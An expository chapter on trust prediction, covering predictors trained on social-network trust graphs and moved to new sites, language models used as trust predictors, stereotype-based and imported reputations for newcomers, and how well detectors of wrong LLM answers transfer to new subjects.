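The people in the last section had seen the work of the assistant or partner they judged. On a website with thousands of members, most pairs of members have no such history. A trust predictor is a program that uses recorded relationships to estimate whether one member would trust another. *TCHG* (2026) lists making recommendations and looking for fake reviews among the uses of trust predictors. A new site has few recorded relationships, so its operator might want a predictor trained on data from an older site.

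### Training on a trust graph

In *Predicting Positive and Negative Links in Online Social Networks*, Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg (2010) built a simple predictor and tested it on three trust graphs. On the product-review site Epinions, members declared that they trusted or distrusted other reviewers. On the technology site Slashdot, they marked each other as friends or foes, and on Wikipedia, they voted for or against making someone an administrator. Each link runs from a trustor *u* to a trustee *v* and has a positive or negative sign.

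To create a training case, the researchers hide the sign of one link, from *u* to *v*, and describe its surroundings with 23 numbers. Seven of these are counts: the positive, negative and total links that *v* has received, the same three for links that *u* has given, and the number of neighbours the two share. The other 16 concern triads, which are groups of *u*, *v* and some third member *w*. The link between *u* and *w* and the link between *w* and *v* can each run either way and have either sign, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 arrangements. Each number counts the third members who fit one arrangement.

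The label to predict is the link's hidden sign. The predictor multiplies each of the 23 numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total *s*, and gives 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) as the probability that the link is positive. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training finds the weights that make the known signs most probable.

A fixed rule would be simpler than learned weights, but it is hard to choose one. Suppose *u* distrusts *w*, and *w* distrusts *v*. According to balance theory, the enemy of my enemy is my friend, so *u* should trust *v*. According to status theory, people distrust those they rank below themselves, so *u* ranks above *w*, *w* ranks above *v*, and *u* should distrust *v*. Leskovec and colleagues found that the learned weights partly agreed with each theory and partly contradicted it.

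Other predictors have different labels and outputs. The one in *CAT* (2025) estimates how much *u* will trust *v* at a later date, both overall and in a particular context. *CAT* also notes that some datasets record only trust. The predictor then learns whether a link exists, and a missing link counts as distrust even if the two members have never met. A low output can therefore mean on one site that two members are probably hostile, and on another that they are probably strangers.

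Many recent predictors are graph neural networks. They compute a list of numbers for each member by repeatedly combining information from the member's neighbours, then use two members' lists to predict trust between them.

### Why scales need aligning

A predictor can also learn about individuals, for instance that people trust whatever member 4127 writes. That is useless on another site, where member 4127 is someone else. Every graph has link counts and positions in triads, so a rule based on them can at least be applied elsewhere. For this reason, *Understanding Social Networks using Transfer Learning* (Sun, Staab and Kunegis, 2019) uses only such structural features. It leaves out members' locations and the content of messages, which might improve predictions on one site but be unavailable on the next.

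The same number of links can still mean different things on different networks. In their example, someone with 20 friends may be influential in a classroom but not on Facebook. A program that learned in the classroom to trust anyone with more than 20 links will therefore make mistakes on Facebook. The cue may keep its meaning if the program instead compares each member's number of links with other members'.

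### How TraNet works

The method of Sun and colleagues, TraNet, makes this comparison before it learns anything about trust. It has five steps:

1. Compute five features for every member: total links, incoming links, outgoing links, the local clustering coefficient (the probability that two of the member's neighbours are linked to each other) and PageRank (how often someone following links at random would arrive at that member).
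2. Put the link counts and PageRank on a common scale, separately for each site.
3. Average each feature over the member's neighbours, then average those averages in the same way, for five rounds. With the original five, this makes 30 features.
4. Train a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees whose outputs are combined, to predict the known labels on the older site.
5. Compute the same 30 features on the new site and apply the trained forest.

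The second step works because link counts in real networks roughly follow a power law, in which the share of members with *d* links is proportional to *d*^(−α). TraNet estimates α for each site and replaces *d* with *d*^(α−1). If the power law holds and counts start at 1, the share of members with at least *d* links is 1/*d*^(α−1), so the new value is one divided by that share. A member with 20 links gets a value of 20 on a site where α is 2, which corresponds to the top 5%, and 400 on a site where α is 3, which corresponds to the top 0.25%.

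PageRank needs a different correction. Members' PageRank values add up to 1, so they shrink as a network grows, and TraNet divides them by the lowest value possible in that network. The clustering coefficient needs no correction because it is already a proportion between 0 and 1. None of this requires data from the other site, so an operator could train the forest before the new site opened.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on trust by training it on Slashdot (79,120 users) or Epinions (131,828 users) and then applying it to ARIS, a forum run by the German company Software AG. Of the 4,216 active users on ARIS, 885 were labelled as trusted. They compared TraNet with direct reuse, which skips the second step, and with two existing transfer methods, SVD and TrAdaBoost. SVD transforms the features by factorising a matrix, while TrAdaBoost needs some labels from the new site. They also trained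 a predictor on part of ARIS itself.

| Method | AUROC on ARIS, trained on Slashdot | AUROC on ARIS, trained on Epinions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse | 0.763 | 0.676 |
| SVD | 0.609 | 0.686 |
| TrAdaBoost | 0.670 | 0.689 |
| TraNet | 0.826 | 0.750 |
| Trained on ARIS itself | 0.859 | 0.859 |

Alignment closed about 65% of the gap between direct reuse and training on ARIS when the older site was Slashdot, and about 41% when it was Epinions. The two existing methods did worse than direct reuse on the move from Slashdot. TraNet did not do worse than direct reuse on either move, but two moves to a single forum are very little evidence. It is unclear why Slashdot was the better training site, given that Epinions is the one where members explicitly declare trust. Perhaps this is because Slashdot members, like ARIS members, mostly respond to each other's comments.

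The labels are a more serious problem, because no one had labelled individual members of Slashdot or Epinions as trusted. The researchers computed these labels with EigenTrust, an algorithm that gives members a high score if other high-scoring members trust them. The forest was therefore trained to reproduce the output of EigenTrust, and one of the forest's inputs, PageRank, is a very similar algorithm. The result shows that members who would score well on Slashdot resemble those labelled as trusted on ARIS, but not that experience of honest and dishonest members on one site helped to identify them on another.

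### Other tests across networks

The older paper by Leskovec and colleagues tests trust more directly, because its labels are what members declared about each other. They report that when they trained their predictor on one of the three sites and tested it on another, its performance fell only slightly. Signs were harder to predict on Wikipedia than on the other two sites, yet predictors trained on Wikipedia did nearly as well on those sites as predictors trained on them.

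This is the best evidence that structural cues to trust carry over, but the sites had similar shares of positive links: 85% on Epinions, 77% on Slashdot and 79% on Wikipedia. Moving a predictor to a site where distrust is common would be a harder test.

TraNet grew out of *Predicting User Roles in Social Networks using Transfer Learning with Feature Transformation* (2016), in which Sun, Kunegis and Staab studied roles using the messages that Wikipedia users leave on each other's talk pages. They trained a predictor on each of 28 language editions and tested it on the other 27, which makes 756 pairs. Aligning the features raised average AUROC by 1% for identifying administrators and by 6% for identifying bots. Replacing each feature with its rank did not help, which they attribute to losing information about how far apart the values are.

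For administrators, even direct reuse did better on average than training on part of the same edition. Sun and colleagues suggest that this was because part of an edition provided too little data. The 2019 paper supports this explanation. It included only the 14 editions with at least 25 administrators, and on those, training within an edition did better than TraNet, with an average AUROC of 0.997 compared with 0.982. TraNet beat direct reuse on those editions by only a little over 1%, so most of the transfer did not depend on alignment.

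The 2016 study also included an indirect test of trust. The researchers trained predictors of four roles on Boards.ie, a large Irish forum, and applied them to the Software AG forum, where they had no role labels but knew which users were trusted. Users who looked most like administrators, moderators or subscribers were trusted more often than average, and users who looked most like banned users were trusted less often. The study reports an average of about 40%, although the later paper's figures for the same forum give 21%.

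*Microscopic Evolution of Social Networks by Triad Position Profile* (Yang, Dong and Chawla, 2013) had already shown that positions in triads transfer better than many standard features. Its profile counts how often a member occupies each of five positions in a triad, such as the middle of a triad whose two ends are not linked. The profile was used to predict which newcomers to a network would later be among the best-connected fifth. That outcome is prominence rather than trust, but the study is useful because it reports results for every pair of four networks: collaborations in physics, collaborations in computer science, emails at the company Enron, and Facebook posts.

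The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which depend on how common prominent members are, so they are comparable only within one test network. When trained on Facebook and tested on physics, standard features such as PageRank scored 0.36, about half the 0.71 they reached when trained on physics. The triad profile lost much less, falling from 0.72 to 0.62. In the other direction, from physics to Facebook, the profile lost more than half its score, falling from 0.43 to 0.19, although it usually loses less than standard features, as Yang and colleagues emphasise. On the computer science network, which had only about 100 training cases, the profile scored higher when trained on Facebook (0.31) than when trained on that network (0.22).

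### Language models in place of a transferred predictor

An operator can avoid choosing an older site by describing part of the trust graph to a language model in text and asking how much one member trusts another. Wang and colleagues tested this approach in LLM4Trust with eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5. They compared nine prompting methods. Six were basic: no worked examples, one example, three examples, a statement of expert knowledge, an assigned role, and an instruction to reason step by step. The other three combined these.

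They began with small artificial graphs, usually of five members, and asked questions about five properties of trust:

- **Change over time:** when did a chain of trust from *u* to *v* first exist?
- **Asymmetry:** if *u* trusts *v* and no chain leads back, how much does *v* trust *u*? The correct answer is 0.
- **Conditional transitivity:** how much does *u* trust *v* through a chain of other members? The correct answer is the lowest level in the chain.
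- **Composability:** if several chains connect them, what range of trust is reasonable?
- **Context:** if *u* trusts *v* in some contexts, how much does *u* trust *v* in a new one? The correct answer is again 0.

With the best prompt for each property, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 97% on composability and 100% on the other four. This mostly shows that the model can apply a rule it has been given. On conditional transitivity, it scored 5% with no help, 99% with three examples and 100% with expert knowledge. The expected answer takes the lowest level in the chain, which is one convention among several and can't be inferred from the question.

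The context question counts any transfer of trust between contexts as an error. If *u* gives *v* a high score for coding and the question is about driving, the expected answer is 0. But as the last section showed, some transfer is reasonable when performance in the two contexts is correlated. Doing well on this question is therefore no evidence that a model can judge how much trust should transfer.

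Wang and colleagues then tested three of the models on five real graphs: Advogato, where open-source programmers rate each other's skills; PGP, where people vouch for each other; Epinions; and two Bitcoin trading sites. For each question, the researchers gave the model three worked examples and a small part of the graph around the two members. They compared the models with ten other methods, including graph neural networks trained on either 80% of the labels or just three labels. The table gives the best result of each kind.

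| Graph | Language model, three examples | Rival trained on 80% of labels | Graph neural network, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advogato | 0.673 | 0.744 | 0.518 |
| PGP | 0.850 | 0.872 | 0.714 |
| Epinions | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.783 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 0.678 | 0.682 | 0.496 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 0.609 | 0.590 | 0.493 |

For Advogato, PGP and Epinions, the score is the share of pairs that the method put at the right level of trust. For the two Bitcoin graphs, it is the average of performance on trust and performance on distrust, because at least 90% of the ratings are positive. When labels were plentiful, the best rival scored clearly higher than the method on Advogato, slightly higher on PGP and Bitcoin-OTC, about the same on Epinions, and lower on Bitcoin-Alpha. However, a trained rival is slightly ahead on Bitcoin-Alpha when measured by balanced accuracy.

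With three labels, the language models outperformed the competing methods in every comparison, and on the Bitcoin sites those methods had learned almost nothing. If the test cases had the same share of trust as the whole graph, a program that always predicted trust would score about 0.47 on Bitcoin-OTC and 0.48 on Bitcoin-Alpha.

The best graph neural network needed about 1,500 labels on Advogato and 90,000 on PGP to match DeepSeek-V3 when it was given three examples. So an operator with few labels may do better to ask a language model than to train a predictor from scratch. It is unknown whether a language model would also beat a predictor transferred from an older site, because Wang and colleagues trained and tested every competing predictor within a single graph, and the studies of transfer by Leskovec, Sun and their colleagues included no language models.

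The language models were also given more than three labels. Each question included part of the graph, with the trust levels of up to 60 links on Advogato and 50 on the Bitcoin sites. A site that has just opened would not have these links. The two Bitcoin sites collected only 54 and 77 ratings in their first 30 days. Wang and colleagues recommend language models for this period, but their tests used the later ratings. Language models also rely on transfer, because they apply whatever they learned about trust from their training text, and nobody has measured how well that suits a particular site.

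The researchers did carry over one choice, selecting models and prompts on the artificial graphs and using them on the real ones, with mixed results. Claude was best on the artificial graphs, but DeepSeek was best overall on the real ones. On Bitcoin-Alpha, reversing the labels of all three worked examples lowered DeepSeek's score by 36 percentage points. An operator who borrowed examples from a site where the same patterns meant something different might see a similar drop, although no one has tested this.

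### Judging newcomers by their group

Every method so far needs the trustee to have some links. A newcomer has none, so any estimate must rely on other information. Wang and colleagues faced this problem on the Bitcoin sites, where some members appear only in the test period. If only the trustee is new, they tell the language model whom the trustor has trusted before, which shows how trusting the trustor is. If both are new, they give it the site's most recent ratings of other people. Neither input includes any information about the new trustee.

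This makes newcomers easy to harm. The researchers simulated an attacker who reversed 30% of the ratings shown to the model, and DeepSeek's score on Bitcoin-Alpha fell by 11 points. When the attacker also gave the false ratings the latest possible date, the score fell by 22 points. In one case, Llama-4-Maverick's output listed several recent ratings of 0 as a reason to expect low trust for new members generally.

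*Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations Through Stereotypes* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2010) proposes a more discriminating approach for software agents. An agent learns which visible features, such as membership of an organisation, went with good or bad behaviour among the partners it has already dealt with. It then uses those patterns to set its starting estimate for a stranger with the same features.

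The calculation is short. If a trustee has *r* successes and *s* failures, and the starting estimate is *a*, a common formula for trust is

trust = (*r* + 2*a*)/(*r* + *s* + 2)

When *a* is 0.5, this gives Laplace's rule of succession, which appeared earlier in the Gaussian-process example. A stereotype replaces 0.5 with the success rate of similar trustees and counts as much as two observations. Suppose the shopping assistant has found that 90% of orders from registered businesses and 60% of orders from private sellers go well. A new registered business then starts at 0.90 and a new private seller at 0.60. If each completes three of its first ten orders successfully, their scores fall to 0.40 and 0.35, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05.

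In simulations, Burnett and colleagues found that agents who often had to deal with strangers did better when they used stereotypes. That result depends on visible features correlating with behaviour, which isn't guaranteed in a real marketplace as it can be in a simulation.

The formula also corrects a stereotype only for sellers the assistant tries. If it buys only from sellers with a score of at least 0.8, it will never order from a new private seller. Those who would have been reliable have no chance to show it, and the assistant gets no evidence that its estimate for the group is too low.

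An overly favourable stereotype causes a different problem when it moves to another site. Perhaps registered businesses were reliable on the first marketplace because its staff checked the registrations. If the second marketplace lets anyone claim to be registered by ticking a box, a fraudster can do so and start at 0.90. One bad order lowers that account to 1.8/3 = 0.60, below the threshold, but the fraudster can open another account and start at 0.90 again. The assistant has to relearn the whole group's success rate on the new site, because records of individual sellers do not lower the score at which a new account starts.

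### Bringing ratings from another platform

A newcomer to one platform often has a long record on another. Importing that record lets the platform judge the newcomer on their own history instead of guessing from the groups they belong to. A trust predictor, by contrast, works across sites only by ignoring who people are. An imported rating is useful only if the platform can verify that both accounts belong to the same person.

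Zhang (2018), in *Trust Transfer in the Sharing Economy*, surveyed 140 people who took the part of customers on four platforms for services such as renting a room or sharing a car. They judged providers who had star ratings from the platform itself and ratings imported from another. Imported ratings improved a provider's perceived reputation beyond the effect of the platform's own ratings, and perceived reputation in turn affected trust in the provider.

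The survey shows that people use imported ratings, but not whether they are right to, because it did not track whether real hosts or drivers with good ratings elsewhere did better. That would depend partly on what the ratings measured. Zhang describes an eBay seller's ability as knowing how to sell an item and get it to the buyer, and an Airbnb host's as organising a place to stay. These abilities have little in common, but both jobs require an honest description. A seller's good ratings may therefore predict honesty as a host better than competence, although a star rating combines the two.

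Zhang also cites Zacharia and colleagues' example of a Linux expert who has a high reputation on a Linux forum and a low one for work with Windows. Similarly, Song and Barber (2026) note in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* that someone might trust a person on LinkedIn for professional advice but not a person on Instagram for financial advice.

One way to allow for such differences is to count each imported rating as a fraction of a local one. Suppose a new host has 50 ratings from another platform, 48 of them good, and the starting estimate is 0.5. The formula used for stereotypes then gives the following results.

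| Weight of an imported rating | Trust on arrival | Trust after 3 good local stays out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

A host's old record hides a very poor start on the new platform if it is given full weight. With a weight of 0.1, the host still begins well ahead of an unknown newcomer, but ten stays on the new platform are enough to reveal the problem. The right weight depends on how well performance on one platform predicts performance on the other. Measuring that requires data on people with records on both, which Zhang's survey did not collect.

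Ratings, like link counts, need aligning between platforms. An average of 4.7 stars might put a seller in the top tenth on a platform where customers are strict, but in the bottom half on one where nearly everyone gives five stars. Converting each average to a rank among the platform's members would correct for this difference in scale, but it would not show whether customers on the two platforms were rating different things.

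If providers can choose which ratings to import, someone with good ratings on one platform and terrible ones on another will import only the good ones. Song and Barber also warn that reputation systems are vulnerable to fake reviews, collusion, and attacks in which one person runs many accounts. A platform that accepts ratings from elsewhere also accepts the results of any such fraud, so a cheat has reason to build a record wherever the checks are weakest.

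## Whether a learned detector of wrong answers works on new subjects

An imported rating summarises a seller's whole record, but someone who asks a language model about a drug's side effects has to judge a single answer. The model may be right about most drugs and wrong about this one. An error detector can make that judgement for them, with the answering model as the trustee. Developers usually train detectors on questions whose answers they know, such as trivia and school mathematics, but users may ask about anything.

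### Three ways to score an answer

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Connecticut and a language model answers "Hartford".

The simplest detector uses the answering model's own probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The detector combines the probabilities of the tokens the model chose, for instance by taking the lowest. If the model gave "Hart" 0.90 and "ford" 0.99, the score is 0.90. Other versions ask the model to state how sure it is, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

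A correctness model is a separate model that learns from records of right and wrong answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, build one as follows:

1. Put thousands of questions to an answering model and collect its answers.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong, using a judge that has the correct answers.
3. Show a second language model the question, the answer and the name of the model that gave it, and ask whether the answer is correct.
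4. Adjust the second model until it gives "yes" a high probability for right answers and a low one for wrong answers.
5. For a new answer, use the probability of "yes" as the score.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the answering model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer. The developer records the activations at one layer and one token for many answers of known correctness, then fits a weight to each number so that the weighted sum separates right answers from wrong ones. Applying the same weights to a new answer's activations gives its score.

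How well a probe detects wrong answers depends heavily on the token used. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions and got an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer, such as the end of "Hartford". The best score based on the model's own probabilities was 0.75. However, a probe needs access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial systems don't have.

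### Findings from 2019 to 2024

Studies of detectors often report calibration as expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers compute it by grouping answers with similar stated probabilities and finding the gap between each group's average probability and the share of its answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An ECE of 0.10 means the probabilities are off by about ten percentage points on average. A detector that gives every answer the base rate has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, so a low ECE alone doesn't make a detector useful.

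Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested the calibration of image classifiers on photographs distorted in 16 ways at five strengths. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy for poor calibration, rescales a model's scores by a constant chosen on labelled data from the training domain. It gave good calibration on clean and slightly distorted images, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose sharply as the distortion increased. Averaging several separately trained networks stayed best calibrated under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

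Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied a system that could decline to answer. They trained BERT to find answers in passages from the SQuAD dataset, then tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset. Their correctness model predicted whether an answer was right from seven cues: BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. The table shows how many questions the system could answer while getting 80% of those answers right, averaged over 20 pairings of five other datasets.

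| How the system decides what to answer | Share answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% |
| Correctness model trained on SQuAD | 53.7% |
| Correctness model trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% |

BERT was overconfident on unfamiliar questions. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on other datasets. A lower base rate of correct answers could explain the whole drop. BERT got 81% of SQuAD questions right and an average of 39% on the other datasets. Adjusting the 80% (odds of 4) for this difference gives odds of 4 × (0.39/0.61)/(0.81/0.19) = 0.60, a probability of about 37%, which is lower than the actual 45%.

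The overconfidence was most harmful when familiar and unfamiliar questions were mixed, because a single cutoff then accepted too many answers to the unfamiliar ones. When all the questions came from SQuAD, or all from the other dataset, BERT's own probability did about as well as the correctness model.

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a 52-billion-parameter language model to predict whether it would get a question right before it answered. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and used the share of correct answers as the training label. They tested the predictions on other tasks, and repeated the test after training on four tasks. The table gives AUROC and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better).

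| Test task | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Trained on trivia: Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Trained on four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

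After training on trivia, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities for them were poor. On LAMBADA it gave nearly every question a low probability and got a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. The wider training included the first four tasks, so only the GSM8K row shows how varied training affected results on an unfamiliar task.

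Orgad and colleagues were more pessimistic about probes. They trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others, using four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat the lowest token probability in the answer, a score that needs no training. When they did, the training and test tasks mostly called for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

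The evaluation counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, because a reversed signal still helps separate right answers from wrong ones, and it used the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset. A developer without labels from the new domain could do neither, so the probes would probably have done worse in use.

### Ranking transfers better than calibration

More recent correctness models show the same gap between ranking and calibration. Xiao and colleagues trained one on eight models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, and compared it on TriviaQA with a correctness model trained on TriviaQA itself. The two ranked answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.895. But the transferred model had an ECE of 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the local one, until the researchers recalibrated it on a small sample of TriviaQA answers. The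 ranking comparison somewhat favours the transferred model, because it was trained on answers from eight models and the local one on answers from only one.

Its ranking may have transferred because it could check answers against its own knowledge. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did, which they attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. When shown only the questions, the two models predicted about equally well whether Llama would answer correctly, with accuracies of 78.2% and 77.6%. A correctness model that relies on knowledge should work on any subject it has good knowledge of, but transfer between tests of general knowledge does not show how well it would work on a subject where it lacks that knowledge.

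Developers can also train a model to give more accurate confidence estimates. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama3.1-70B. For each training question, they sampled several answers and measured how often the most common one appeared. They worked out how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to output that figure as its confidence. If answers that appeared in eight samples out of ten were right 60% of the time, the model would be trained to output 0.6.

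The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K and TriviaQA. For GPT-4.1-mini the results were:

| Test set | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
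| LegalBench (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

AUROC rose by an average of 0.17 on the familiar datasets and 0.05 on the new ones. Calibration became excellent on the familiar datasets, improved on medicine and law, and got worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model may answer such questions wrongly in the same way every time, which would make agreement between samples weaker evidence of a right answer than it was in training. This cue-meaning shift could explain the worse calibration.

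Transfer was limited even between two ways of asking about confidence. Training GPT-4.1-mini to state a probability for one answer did not make it better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training it on the choice did not improve its stated probabilities. Training on both tasks improved the stated probabilities in each model. It also made GPT-4.1-mini better at the choice, but made Llama slightly worse at it.

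A model that is poorly calibrated in a new domain can be overconfident or underconfident. BERT was overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but the trivia-trained model of Kadavath and colleagues was mostly underconfident. The detector in *RoboJev* (2026), which judges from images whether a robot has completed a task, was also often underconfident in unseen domains. Its ECE rose from 0.032 on a familiar robot to 0.148 in those domains.

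*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tested Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities. A curve fitted on another dataset sometimes worked better than one fitted on the target dataset. This happened when the confidence errors on the target dataset were too small to learn from and the errors on both datasets were in the same direction. If the model had been overconfident on one dataset and underconfident on the other, the borrowed curve would have made its calibration worse.

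Calibration does sometimes carry over to new subjects. The method in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), which adjusts a model's confidence over several turns of a conversation, worked almost as well when the researchers fitted it on TriviaQA and tested it on science questions. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) reports that trained uncertainty estimates worked about as well on social science as on other subjects, although the training data contained almost no social science. In both cases, the new questions probably required much the same kind of factual recall as the old ones.

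*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) is a stronger counterexample, because it tested transfer from mathematics to factual questions. It trained a companion model to judge another model's answers while that other model was also being trained. The companion remained well calibrated on the factual questions. Agreement between repeated answers ranked the factual answers well, with an AUROC of 0.739, but was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.322.

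### How far probes transfer

Results for probes vary widely. The table compares each detector's performance on its training dataset with its performance on other datasets. The last column gives the share of the detector's advantage over chance (its AUROC minus 0.5) that remains on the other datasets.

| Detector | AUROC within | AUROC across | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination neurons, six domains | 0.783 | 0.563 | 22% |
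| SAPLMA, four datasets | 0.778 | 0.678 | 64% |
| ICR Probe, four datasets | 0.825 | 0.738 | 73% |
| TriLens, four datasets | 0.907 | 0.848 | 86% |
| Probe on Qwen2-7B, trained on TruthfulQA | 0.901 | 0.660 | 40% |
| Probe on GPT-2, trained on TruthfulQA | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0% |

The first row comes from *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), which looked for individual neurons whose activity predicts wrong answers. The next three come from *TriLens* (2026), and the last two from *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). Only rows from the same paper are directly comparable, because moving a detector from one set of trivia to another is easier than moving it from trivia to law.

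TriLens may transfer better than the two older probes because it measures how widely the answering model's provisional prediction at each layer spreads probability over possible tokens. This spread measures uncertainty whatever the subject, whereas raw activations also record what the text is about. That would fit Orgad and colleagues' finding that token probabilities accounted for most of the performance that carried over between datasets.

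Probes tend to work on new datasets that call for the same skill. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes on standalone sums and used them to find mistakes in sums within longer chains of reasoning. These probes were about 85% accurate, nearly matching probes trained on the chains. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes for truth transferred well among statements about city locations, the uses of medicines and word definitions.

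Transfer between different skills usually works poorly. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit from transferring confidence signals between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *TDGNet* (2026) examined diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing one token after another. A linear probe trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.50 on trivia, no better than chance. The paper's own detector, which analyses patterns of attention between tokens, reached 0.55, which is still too weak to be much use.

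The answering model also matters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved correctness probes between three datasets and measured how much more accurate they were than always guessing the more common outcome. On a Llama model, the probes kept 81% of this advantage. On Gemma and Qwen models, they were less accurate than always guessing. This measure uses a fixed cutoff, so a change in the base rate could cause this failure even if the probes still ranked answers well.

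### Learning which subjects are hard

A detector could score well in training without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones within any subject. Suppose it has learned only that a model gets 90% of geography questions right and 50% of tax law questions right. It gives every geography answer a score of 0.9 and every tax answer 0.5. With 100 questions on each subject, there are 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, or 8,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The detector orders 4,500 pairs correctly and 500 incorrectly, and ties on the other 3,400. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700)/8,400, or 0.74, and its ECE is 0. On a new subject, where it gives every answer the same score, its AUROC is 0.5.

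Researchers can check whether differences between groups have raised a detector's AUROC by computing it separately for each group. *Grounding Probes* (2026) did this for answers from six language models, whose rates of hallucination (stating things their source text did not support) ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%. The AUROC was 0.924 for all the answers together and averaged 0.896 within each model's answers, so differences between the models had raised the score only slightly.

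The base rate of wrong answers strongly affects the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that get flagged. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of the scientific answers contained hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of the common-sense answers. Cutoffs learned on subjects with many hallucinations scored 0.82 to 0.85 on other such subjects and 0.06 on common sense. A detector that flagged every answer would score 0.96 on the scientific answers and 0.05 on the common-sense ones, so both the high and low scores mostly reflect base rates.

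Difficulty can also vary from question to question within a subject. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether their predictor had learned more than how hard each question is in general. They compared two models, A and B, with the same design but different training text, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. A's average predicted chance of success was 0.46 on the questions only A got right and 0.41 on those only B got right. B's averages were 0.48 on the questions only B got right and 0.41 on those only A got right. If the predictions had reflected only general difficulty, both models would have had higher averages on the same set of questions. Each model had therefore learned something about its own knowledge, but the effect was small.

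Some of what a detector learns about question difficulty carries over to new subjects. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes on TriviaQA to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. The probes beat the alternatives tested on most other datasets, but neither they nor the alternatives could predict success on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. This suggests that trivia questions and mathematics problems are hard for a model for largely different reasons.

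Differences in base rates between subjects cannot explain why hallucination neurons transfer poorly. Their AUROC of 0.783 comes from tests within single domains, where a detector that used only each domain's average would have scored 0.5. The neurons may still have responded to any differences in difficulty between topics within a domain.

### Wording and format

Probes can also learn features of the wording that happen to correlate with truth in the training data. In the clearest case, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, then tested them on the same kind of statement with "not" added. At some early layers, the probes were almost perfect on the first kind but had an AUROC near 0 on the second, which means they nearly always rated false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. They may have learned to detect whether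 words like "Paris" and "France" belong together, which is a sign of truth in "Paris is in France" but of falsehood in "Paris is not in France". Probes in the middle layers transferred well between the two kinds, so a developer could avoid the problem by using those layers, but tests on statements without "not" would give no reason to prefer them.

The format of a question can also affect transfer. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested how well probes for correct code transfer between harder and easier sets of programming problems. Probes trained on the harder problems worked well on the easier ones, especially when trained on a version of the harder set whose prompts closely resembled those of the easier set. AUROCs were lower when probes were trained on the easier problems and tested on the harder ones.

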